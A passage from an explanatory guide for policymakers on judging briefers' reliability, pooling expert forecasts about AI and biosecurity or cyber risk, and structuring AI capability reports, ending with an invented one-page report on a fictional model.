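| Tends to play down | 0.70 | 0.02 | 62% | 11% |

A report counts for more when it goes against the briefer's usual position, such as a warning from someone who usually reassures. Schum and Martin found the same for witnesses who testify against their own preference. They also point out that a biased witness need not be lying. An overseer can use a report from a company with an obvious interest, provided the overseer knows which conclusion the company would prefer.

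The same calculation applies to a developer's silence. Suppose the developer runs the test itself and publishes the result only if the model fails, since a pass would be alarming. If the overseer knows the developer ran the test, silence means that the model passed, and justifies a probability of 67%. If the overseer sees only an even chance that the developer ran it, silence justifies 29%. Schum and Martin likewise concluded that a party's failure to produce evidence can be at least as informative as testimony.

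### Do people make these adjustments?

Johnson, a US Army researcher, tested 22 soldiers who had just trained to interpret aerial images. Each problem involved two urns of colored balls. In the most lopsided pair, one urn had 95 red balls and five blue, and the other had the reverse. Somebody drew balls from one urn, and an "agent" reported their colors. The soldiers knew exactly how often each agent told the truth, from 60% of the time to always. They had to say which urn the balls more likely came from and give the odds.

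The soldiers nearly always chose the right urn, and they lowered their odds for less reliable agents, but not by the right amount. Of the 21 soldiers whose answers Johnson analyzed, 20 described working out odds from the balls and then multiplying by the agent's reliability. If the agent who was right 60% of the time reported one red ball from the lopsided pair, this method would give odds of 19 × 0.6, or about 11 to 1. The correct odds are 1.4 to 1, because an agent who is wrong 40% of the time is barely more reliable than a coin toss.

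Most of the soldiers' answers were too cautious, because the soldiers also underrated the evidence from the balls. They became less cautious as the agents became less reliable, and with the least reliable agent they were generally too confident. An overseer who discounts a rumor only slightly is probably too confident as well.

Schum and Martin gave 20 Rice University students written testimony from 12 invented criminal cases. When the students judged each witness's testimony as a whole, they gave a second witness who repeated the first one's account about as much weight as the first (0.84 to 1.16 times as much). They also ignored contradictions between witnesses, or counted them as support, nearly half the time.

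The students then estimated the parts separately, such as how likely the witness was to say this if it had happened and if it had not. Schum and Martin combined these estimates with formulas like the one above. The second witness now got only 0.17 to 0.66 times the weight of the first, and contradictory testimony was treated as contradictory. The study was small, and it could check whether each student was consistent but not whether the weights were right. Still, it suggests that writing down a, b, h and f separately is worthwhile even when all four are guesses.

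### The Admiralty code

Intelligence services have long tried to judge a source separately from the information it provides. Britain's naval intelligence staff devised the best-known system for this around the time of the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. Under this system, called the Admiralty code, an officer gives each report a letter for the source, from A ("completely reliable") to E ("unreliable"), and a number for the information, from 1 ("confirmed by other sources") to 5 ("improbable"). F and 6 mean the officer can't judge. A report graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true.

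The officer is supposed to choose the letter and the number independently. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, cites an army exercise in which officers gave 74% of the graded reports the same grade, B2. The letter and number matched, as in A1, B2 or C3, in 87% of the graded reports. If the number usually follows the letter, it adds very little information.

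Samet asked 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course how likely a report was to be true, given each pair of grades. These are some of their average answers.

| | A: completely reliable source | C: fairly reliable source | E: unreliable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: confirmed by other sources | 96% | 87% | 75% |
| 3: possibly true | 74% | 60% | 40% |
| 5: improbable | 38% | 25% | 14% |

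The captains gave the number about twice as much weight as the letter. They agreed well on the order of the grades but much less on what each grade meant. For a report from a "fairly reliable" source with no number attached, their answers ranged from 40% to 80%. Only ten of the 37 treated the two grades as independent.

*The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which analysts judged the same pairs of grades twice. The analysts' two answers differed more when the grades in a pair conflicted, as in A5 or E1, than when they matched.

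An overseer could borrow the code's two grades without its scales, by asking separately how good the test was and how faithfully the briefer reports tests. The scales would need changes for this purpose. A 1 requires confirmation by other sources, but Samet asked what the grade is worth when a few sources confirm each other's highly improbable story. Three briefings based on one developer's test could get a 1. A single letter also doesn't show which way a source errs, so a briefer who exaggerates and one who understates might both get a C.

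### Where the numbers can come from

The best source for h and f is the briefer's record. An overseer's staff can compare old briefings with the test results behind them. If the model passed 20 of those tests and the briefer reported 19 of them as passes, h is about 0.95. If the model failed another 20 and the briefer reported three of those as passes, f is about 0.15. Staff who have no record can ask the briefer to summarize a set of old results that includes both passes and failures, then estimate h and f in the same way.

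The study of health news described earlier gives a rough starting point. In it, Sumner and colleagues found that 10% to 18% of news stories exaggerated a claim that the press release had reported properly. An f of 0.15 is in that range, though journalists writing about health may err more or less often than officials summarizing AI tests.

The testers are the people to ask about a and b, because they can try the exercise on models whose abilities they already know and on weaker models that ought to fail.

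All these figures will be rough. Three errors in 20 are compatible with a true f anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Across that range, with the other numbers unchanged, a reported pass justifies a belief between 32% and 61%. Even this wide range rules out both ignoring the report and treating it as if it were the test. It may also be enough for a decision. The hospital in the previous section should buy its protection if the chance of an attack is above 30%, and an overseer with the same cutoff would act at either end of the range.

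An overseer who can estimate only one of the two numbers should estimate f, the chance of hearing the report if the claim is false. The chance of hearing it if the claim is true, h, can't be more than 1, so the report can't multiply the odds by more than 1/f. If a briefer would describe a failed test as a success one time in ten, a report of success from that briefer can't raise the odds more than tenfold, so a claim that started at 1% can't get much above 9%.

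The sums also show how useful it is to read the original. After one briefer's report, the overseer in the example is 46% sure, but there is a one-in-three chance that the briefer got the test result wrong. Looking it up would raise the overseer's confidence to 67% if the model passed and lower it to 5% if the briefer was wrong.

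## Commission and read the judgments of several experts

Looking up a test result can correct a briefer's mistake, but many decisions depend on something that nobody has tested or that hasn't happened yet. A hospital deciding how much to spend on security needs to know how likely an attack is over the next year or two. For questions like this, an overseer can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts.

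### When to ask experts and when to run a test

Expert elicitation is a poor way to find out something that could be measured. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), M. Granger Morgan, who works on engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, says it is neither a cheap nor an easy alternative to research. Experts should start from the best research available, and an overseer should turn to them only if that research will still leave too little knowledge for a timely decision. On some topics, nobody knows enough to make an informed prediction.

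*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters how AI might affect the risk of epidemics. Most of them thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. FRI and the biosecurity group SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already matched the virologists. Finding out what AI could do at the time required testing it rather than asking experts.

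FRI needed the experts' judgment to estimate how much danger this ability created, because the test couldn't measure that. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. The experts also assessed remedies. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

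### The steps

1. Write a question with a checkable answer. "Are hospitals at risk from AI?" has none. "Will a cyberattack stop this hospital from admitting patients for at least 24 hours before January 1, 2028?" does.
2. Choose experts who know different things and work for different employers, and add a skilled forecaster. Ask them all to declare their financial interests.
3. Send everyone the same evidence pack, with original test results, past trends and the best arguments on each side.
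4. Collect a first estimate from each expert in private, with reasons, before the group talks.
5. Hold a discussion. The person running it should ask whoever gave the highest and lowest estimates to explain them, and check that everyone understood the question in the same way.
6. Collect revised estimates, again in private. The experts don't have to agree.
7. Pool the estimates using a rule chosen in advance.
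8. Keep a record of each expert's first and final estimates, their reasons, and what would change their mind.

When experts make their first estimates privately, a famous or forceful expert can't set the number for everyone else. Without private first estimates, agreement is hard to interpret. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimated how many deaths a year lone attackers might cause by starting epidemics. Six experts and five superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the report and gave similar median estimates. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the report already contained an estimate, which may have influenced theirs.

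### Three methods

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organizers know and the experts don't. One question might ask for a named model's score on a test the developer hasn't published yet. For each question, the expert gives a best estimate and a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the answer. The organizers then calculate two scores. The first, for statistical accuracy, is good if about 18 of 20 answers fall inside the expert's ranges, with the rest split between too high and too low. The second is better when the ranges are narrow. An expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores, and anyone whose accuracy is below a cutoff gets no weight.

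Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that officials relied on this method during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Other groups have used it for public health and aviation safety.

The Sheffield method, known as SHELF, uses discussion instead of weights. Experts first write down their own judgments, then meet with a trained facilitator. Together they agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. This lets them settle on one answer without pretending they have all changed their minds.

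The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") combines features of both. Experts research the question and answer it privately, giving a lowest, highest and best estimate. They then see everyone's answers without names, discuss the differences and answer privately again. The organizers average the second set of answers, usually with equal weights.

| Method | Discussion | How the group gets one answer | Main weakness |
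|---|---|---|---|
| Classical model | Optional | Average weighted by scores on test questions | Good test questions are hard to write |
| SHELF | Essential | The experts agree on it | A forceful expert or weak facilitator can skew the result |
| IDEA | Between two private rounds | Average of the second answers | Experts may move toward the group without good reason |

No single method has become standard. According to *Review of SEE guidelines*, the European Food Safety Authority's guidance covers the classical model, SHELF, and a version of Delphi. In Delphi, experts revise their answers over several rounds, usually without meeting.

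### Do weights based on performance help?

The best evidence for Cooke's performance weights comes from a review by Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) of 33 professional studies. They set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur less than one time in 1,000.

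Performance weights scored higher overall than equal weights because they produced much narrower ranges, even though they were less statistically accurate on the questions held back for scoring. Colson and Cooke's overall score multiplies accuracy by narrowness, so a large enough gain in one can outweigh a loss in the other. An overseer who mainly fears surprises might reasonably prefer the wider, more accurate ranges from equal weights. Critics such as Robert Clemen had already questioned whether the advantage of performance weights would hold up on new questions.

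A short test also does not reliably show which expert is better. Suppose one expert's ranges contain the true answer 80% of the time and another's 60% of the time. On a ten-question test, the weaker expert has a 22% chance of doing at least as well as the stronger one.

Selection matters more when the group's members differ widely in skill. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared AI forecasting systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. A team of the ten best AI systems finished only 0.26 points behind the professionals, a gap that could easily be luck, while a team of all 274 finished 12.08 points behind. An overseer who has chosen six good experts has less to gain from weighting them unequally, and can use equal weights unless there are plenty of relevant test questions.

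### Three experts and one hospital

Suppose three experts answer the hospital question in step 1, and their final estimates are 5%, 20% and 60%.

| Pooling rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (5 + 20 + 60) / 3 | 28% |
| Median | The middle estimate | 20% |
| Pooled odds | Cube root of 0.053 × 0.25 × 1.5, which is 0.27, turned back into a probability | 21% |
| Performance weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 60 | 15% |

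None of these rules is always right. The median doesn't reflect how extreme the other estimates are, while pooled odds are very sensitive to an expert who is nearly certain. If the lowest estimate were 0.1% instead of 5%, the median would stay at 20% and the mean would fall only to 27%, but the pooled odds would give 7%. Weights can matter even more. If the expert who said 60% had earned the weight of 0.6 and the one who said 5% the weight of 0.1, the weighted average would be 42.5%. Someone who chooses the rule after seeing the estimates can therefore pick whichever of these results they prefer.

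As in the earlier example, the hospital can buy protection for $300,000, which is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 30%. All four results in the table are below 30%, so a board that saw only a pooled figure would not buy the protection, but the experts' reasons might change its mind.

| Estimate | Reason |
|---|---|
| 5% | This hospital has never had such an attack, and its staff watch the network day and night |
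| 20% | About one in five similar hospitals had such an attack in the past two years |
| 60% | The hospital's remote login software has a flaw that AI tools can find in hours, and nobody has fixed it |

Only one expert mentions the flaw, and the hospital's technicians could check for it in an afternoon. If it exists, the other two experts would probably raise their estimates, and the hospital might be able to fix it for far less than $300,000. If it doesn't exist, the highest estimate loses its main support. If all three experts had said 20%, the pooled odds would have been nearly the same, but the board would have had nothing to check.

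### How forecasters have done on AI

In 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants discussed their forecasts in separate groups of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed groups, and finally saw what other groups had said. They could revise their forecasts after each stage. Forecasting ended on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

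Of the 172 questions, 38 have known answers, and FRI has since scored them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had thought the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks were unlikely.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
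| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters overestimated progress in carbon capture, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

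Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, they did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. FRI explains that such rules do well when questions concern rare events that didn't happen or figures that change slowly, as many of these did. Taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average participant and one who beats 84% of the others. Even the median didn't beat the trend rule, so an overseer should ask what would happen if the current trend continued and have the experts explain why they expect something different.

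#### The expert panel

FRI surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025). In the spring of 2026, it asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on May 8, three days before the survey closed. AI had nearly reached the median forecasts for the end of the year with more than seven months to go.

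Superforecasters, previously the more cautious group, expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. LEAP's panelists have raised their forecasts of AI's overall effect on society since the first survey in 2025, and superforecasters have raised theirs more than experts have.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked a wider set of forecasts, including some Todd had made as a LEAP panelist. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel predicted a lower score, but AI had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published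 an AI system's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. The LEAP forecast on this question looks much less mistaken, since its experts had given a 60% chance that AI would succeed on one of these problems by 2040.

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as advances they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

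#### When forecasters expected too much

Forecasters have also overestimated AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some novices could use only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025.

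| Who predicted | Novices completing all three main tasks with the internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst predictions. Only 17 took part, so this may not hold for virologists in general. The trial tested only models from 2025, and Parry and colleagues found that most forecasters still expected the success rate with AI to rise in later years.

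Other forecasts were mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts by 421 volunteers, many of them junior AI professionals who expected very fast progress.

| Question about 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% |
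| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

On balance, forecasters have underestimated AI, especially its test scores, but their errors may share a cause. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd set many forecasts between the old trend and the new one. If others did the same, a dozen low forecasts are closer to one shared mistake than to 12 independent ones. Raising every expert forecast to compensate would have made the laboratory predictions even worse. A safer approach is to check how accurate similar forecasts have been, keeping test scores separate from what people achieve with AI.

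### Read the panel's question as well as its answer

LEAP's first report included three scenarios for AI in 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. FRI asked respondents what percentage of LEAP panelists would eventually choose each one as the best match for what happened. It then presented the average answer as a probability, writing that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two can differ, because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After readers pointed this out, FRI revised both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

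Summaries of expert panels also need checking against the full reports. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objects that an FRI blog post made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI beating them at forecasting, when the full report was more nuanced. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest here, but anyone can compare the blog post with the report.

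A median can also hide a wide spread, as it did for a question about a coding benchmark in LEAP's survey for *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Across LEAP's early surveys, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. An overseer can do more about the disagreement than the uncertainty, because one side may know something the other doesn't. The panelists wrote 1.7 million words explaining their forecasts, far too many for a minister to read, but an adviser could pull out the reasons given for the highest and lowest forecasts.

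### What a panel can't provide

Ten experts are rarely worth ten independent opinions. AI specialists read the same papers, and many have worked for the same few companies. If *n* equally good experts make errors with a correlation of *r*, their average is about as accurate as that of this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten experts provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand provide no more than two. A hospital security manager or a fraud investigator might therefore add more to a panel than another AI researcher.

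An overseer can now add AI forecasts to the experts' judgments. In July 2026, FRI concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. FRI had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done since. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. But researchers still have to find out how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the risk of an attack. Overseers often most need answers to these questions. Several AI systems may also share blind spots.

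Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest could make a panel worse, because the people who know most about unreleased models work for the companies that build them. Company leaders also did well in Todd's comparison. An overseer can include company staff, publish their interests, and show the pooled figure with and without their estimates.

Some experts may not be able to give an honest number. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* points out that standard methods assume a single set of probabilities can express what an expert knows, which isn't always true. Experts who can't give an honest number can give a wide range instead.

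Forecasts about the distant future are the hardest to judge. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* treats the 2022 tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, but acknowledges that experts and superforecasters disagreed substantially. FRI later found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. A good record of forecasting next year's benchmarks is therefore little help in deciding whose estimate of a catastrophe by 2100 to believe.

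Even near-term questions can fail to settle an argument. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, FRI surveyed LEAP's panelists between May 19 and June 10, 2026. It asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. The median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic had already released them, so the order didn't count as restricting an initial release. A legislator who wanted to know whether governments would step in might have counted it, so the question's writers needed to decide beforehand whether such orders would qualify.

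## Write the report so that its uncertainty survives

An overseer who gets reports regularly can ask for them in a fixed format instead of repairing each one afterward. A missing caveat is easy to miss in a paragraph but obvious when the form has a blank line for it. Intelligence agencies, climate scientists, doctors and AI researchers have tried formats like this. Experiments support a few of their features, and the rest are based on experience or common sense.

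### Formats from other fields

Under ODNI's directive, which contains the American scale of probability words, analysts should also describe how good their sources are and separate what those sources reported from their own assumptions and conclusions. If a conclusion depends on an assumption, they should explain what follows if the assumption is wrong. They should also name signs that would change their judgment, say how that judgment differs from their last one, and report significant disagreements between agencies.

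*Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) cites a review of 379 American intelligence estimates written between 1964 and 1994. Only 4% expressed any uncertainty in numbers, and 18% contained no assessment of the uncertainty of their forecasts. The analysts also confused likelihood with confidence.

Rules alone did not fix this. According to the National Intelligence University, the secret 2002 estimate on Iraq already used confidence levels but never explained them, and the first version of ODNI's directive, in 2007, didn't define them either. Every agency based confidence mainly on the quality of its sources, but some also considered how hard the question was or whether somebody might be deceiving them. Giving the reason for a confidence level helps, because all readers can understand "we have only one test", even though "moderate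 confidence" means different things to different readers.

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee made a simpler change after Lord Butler criticized the Iraq dossier for leaving out warnings. It added a box to the front page of every assessment, beside the main judgments, to set out the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. Sir John Scarlett, who chaired the committee when the dossier came out, described the box to the Chilcot inquiry, according to *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*. The front page is a good place for it because many ministers and legislators read no further. But his testimony doesn't show whether the box has changed any decisions.

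The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, rates likelihood and confidence on separate scales. Confidence runs from very low to very high, depending on how much good evidence there is and how much the experts agree. The panel adds a likelihood only when it can estimate a finding's probability, so it can report strong evidence without inventing a figure. However, readers have to learn both scales.

The best experimental evidence for a complete reporting format comes from medicine. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch replaced the small print in drug advertisements with a "drug facts box", a short table comparing what happened to people who took a drug with what happened to people who didn't. In one of two randomized trials they published in 2009, 68% of people who saw the boxes chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw the usual text. In the other, 72%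 could say how much a drug reduced the risk of the condition it was meant to prevent, compared with 9%. Ministers reading about AI are in a different position from patients choosing a medicine, but the trials show that a table can inform readers much better than a block of text.

### STREAM, a standard for AI reports

The most detailed reporting format for AI covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. A report gets one point for each criterion it fully satisfies and half a point for each one where it includes only the minimum.

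The criteria cover what threat a test is about, how the testers built and scored it, what they did to help the model succeed, how the model and people performed, and what the developer concluded. They are specific so that it is harder for developers to give empty answers. For example, one criterion is whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than a general request to "describe how the test was developed".

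A developer should state which scores would count as strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it decided this before the test. In one hypothetical example, science undergraduates score 60% on an easy test. A lower score from a model is strong evidence that it lacks the ability, but a higher score is only weak evidence that it has it.

A developer should also describe notable disagreements, or state that there were none. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, three members of an eight-person safety team object to a risk rating for three different reasons. The report gives each reason and explains how the company's leaders responded.

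STREAM measures only how well a test is reported. A developer could run a poor test, describe it fully and get top marks, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to decide whether a model is safe.

#### What audits have found

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, three of STREAM's creators, applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they assessed, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report. None of the reports met the other seven, which included stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Quality also varied within OpenAI's report, which at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test but only eight of 22 for another.

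One of OpenAI's results shows why such details matter. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 did no better than its predecessor, o1, with both scoring 59%. On a harder version that the test's makers later recommended, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so the audit can't show whether the standard has improved anything, but it can serve as a baseline for a later comparison.

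*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so there was no second result to compare it with. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than 5% about half the time.

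Some evaluators put the test conditions first. SecureBio tested two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the opening paragraph of its report names the versions, gives the dates of access and explains that filters on biological content were switched off. In August 2026 a working group at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organization, took up voluntary conventions for reporting biological tests. The group will not certify tests of individual models (NTI, 2026), so somebody else will have to check whether developers follow the conventions.

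### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Many officials worry that readers will stop believing a report that admits doubt. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, climate change or the number of tigers in India. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second also saw a range, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". All three groups then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

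| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and a vague statement of uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to trust in the number or in its source, while the vague statement lowered both. When van der Bles and colleagues combined all four experiments, the range did lower trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the vague statement. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source (0.03), and the vague statement had a small one (0.21).

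The team then ran a test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Those who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was less certain than those who saw no range did, but they did not trust the figure or the statisticians significantly less. An experiment about immigration found that people responded to the uncertainty in much the same way whatever they thought of immigration.

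Several of the same researchers later found much the same in more countries. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries about Covid-19. Giving a range lowered trust in a figure by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in its source. In a second study, giving a range around a forecast of deaths had no significant effect on trust in the forecast or its source. The second result is especially relevant because AI reports often contain forecasts.

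A report should give a best estimate first and then spell out the range. In one of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, this format did not significantly lower trust in the number, but giving a range with no estimate did, and so did writing the range as "±99,000". Adding only the word "estimated" didn't lower trust, but it didn't make readers think the number was any less certain either.

Doubling or halving the range around a number didn't change how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers may notice a range without noticing how wide it is, so a writer should explain what the width means for the decision.

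Some people also react badly to stated uncertainty, which the averages don't show. A 2019 review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. A minister who expects an unfriendly audience has some reason to worry. Neither van der Bles's experiments nor Kerr's found that admitting uncertainty increased trust, so there is no basis for promising that it will.

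Lower trust is sometimes the right response to stated uncertainty. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, showed Americans information about how well eye protection prevents Covid-19. People told that the evidence was low quality trusted the information less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They had learned something true and adjusted their views. If testers have barely examined a model, an overseer should want the report to make that clear, so that they can adjust their trust in the same way.

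### A one-page capability report

Here is an invented example of the kind of paragraph that overseers often get, about an invented model called Larch 4:

> Larch 4 shows a significant step up in cyber capability. Testing indicates that it is unlikely to pose a serious threat to well-defended organizations at this time, although some uncertainty remains. Experts are monitoring the situation closely.

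The table sets that paragraph beside a one-page report on the same model.

| Field | In the paragraph | In the one-page report |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | "A serious threat to well-defended organizations" | Working alone, Larch 4 can take over a company network whose staff are watching for intruders, in at least one attempt in ten |
| Test and conditions | "Testing indicates" | The developer tried the release version once on each of 60 small simulated networks, November 9–13, 2026. No defenders, no human help, refusals switched off, 50 million tokens per attempt |
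| Result with range | "A significant step up" | 18 of 60 succeeded, or 30% (95% range: 19% to 43%). The previous model succeeded on 4 |
| Is it a lower bound? | Absent | Yes, for undefended networks. The model had one attempt at each and often ran out of tokens |
| Likelihood that the claim is true | "Unlikely" | Unlikely, about 25% (between 10% and 40%), on the US intelligence scale |
| Confidence, and why | "Some uncertainty remains" | Low. Nobody has tried the model on a defended network |
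| Reporting chain | Absent | The developer's testers wrote a 40-page report. A government institute read it and the logs but did not repeat the test. The minister's science adviser read only the report and wrote this page |
| Dissent | Absent | "'Watching' usually means one tired person and a thousand alerts. I'd say 60%." (A senior tester at the developer) |
| What would change the judgment | Absent | The institute will make 40 attempts on a defended network in February. Four or more successes would raise the likelihood above 50%, and none would lower it below 10% |
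| Expiry date | "At this time" | March 1, 2027, or sooner if the developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards |

#### Why each field is there

The exact claim comes first because writers often broaden it. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 academic papers that tested language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. The claim about Larch 4 also goes beyond the test, which had no defenders, but a reader can see that by comparing the first two rows.

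Reports leave out test conditions just as easily. Only 18.4% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave the date of the test. Among those on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21.2% reported whether that feature was on.

The range in the result covers only luck in the 60 attempts. The chance that the test was unrealistic belongs under confidence. The previous model's score is included as a comparison, like the one in a drug facts box, because 18 successes would mean much less if the previous model had succeeded 17 times.

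An overseer can tell from the line about a lower bound which way the result is likely to be wrong. Larch 4's score is likely to be too low only for undefended networks, where more attempts and tokens would raise it, because defenders would lower it.

Likelihood has its own line so that the writer can't substitute the test score for it. Larch 4 succeeded 30% of the time in the test, and the writer thinks there is a 25% chance that it could succeed against defenders. A separate line also makes the likelihood harder to leave out. Dhami notes that even when analysts have to work out a number, it usually doesn't reach the final intelligence report.

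The reporting chain shows who tested the model and who only read about it. An overseer needs this to judge how much the report should change their beliefs, and to see when two reports that agree rely on the same test.

Dissenters should write their own dissents, because a summary by someone who disagrees with them is one more retelling. America's public paper on Iraq, for instance, described the government's leading enrichment experts only as "some" specialists. If nobody dissented, the writer should list who had the chance to.

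A writer who states in advance what would change the judgment can't easily explain away an awkward result later. Stating this in advance also exposes tests that are too small to settle anything. If Larch 4 succeeded in one attempt in ten on average, it would still have a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row, but only a 1.5% chance of failing 40.

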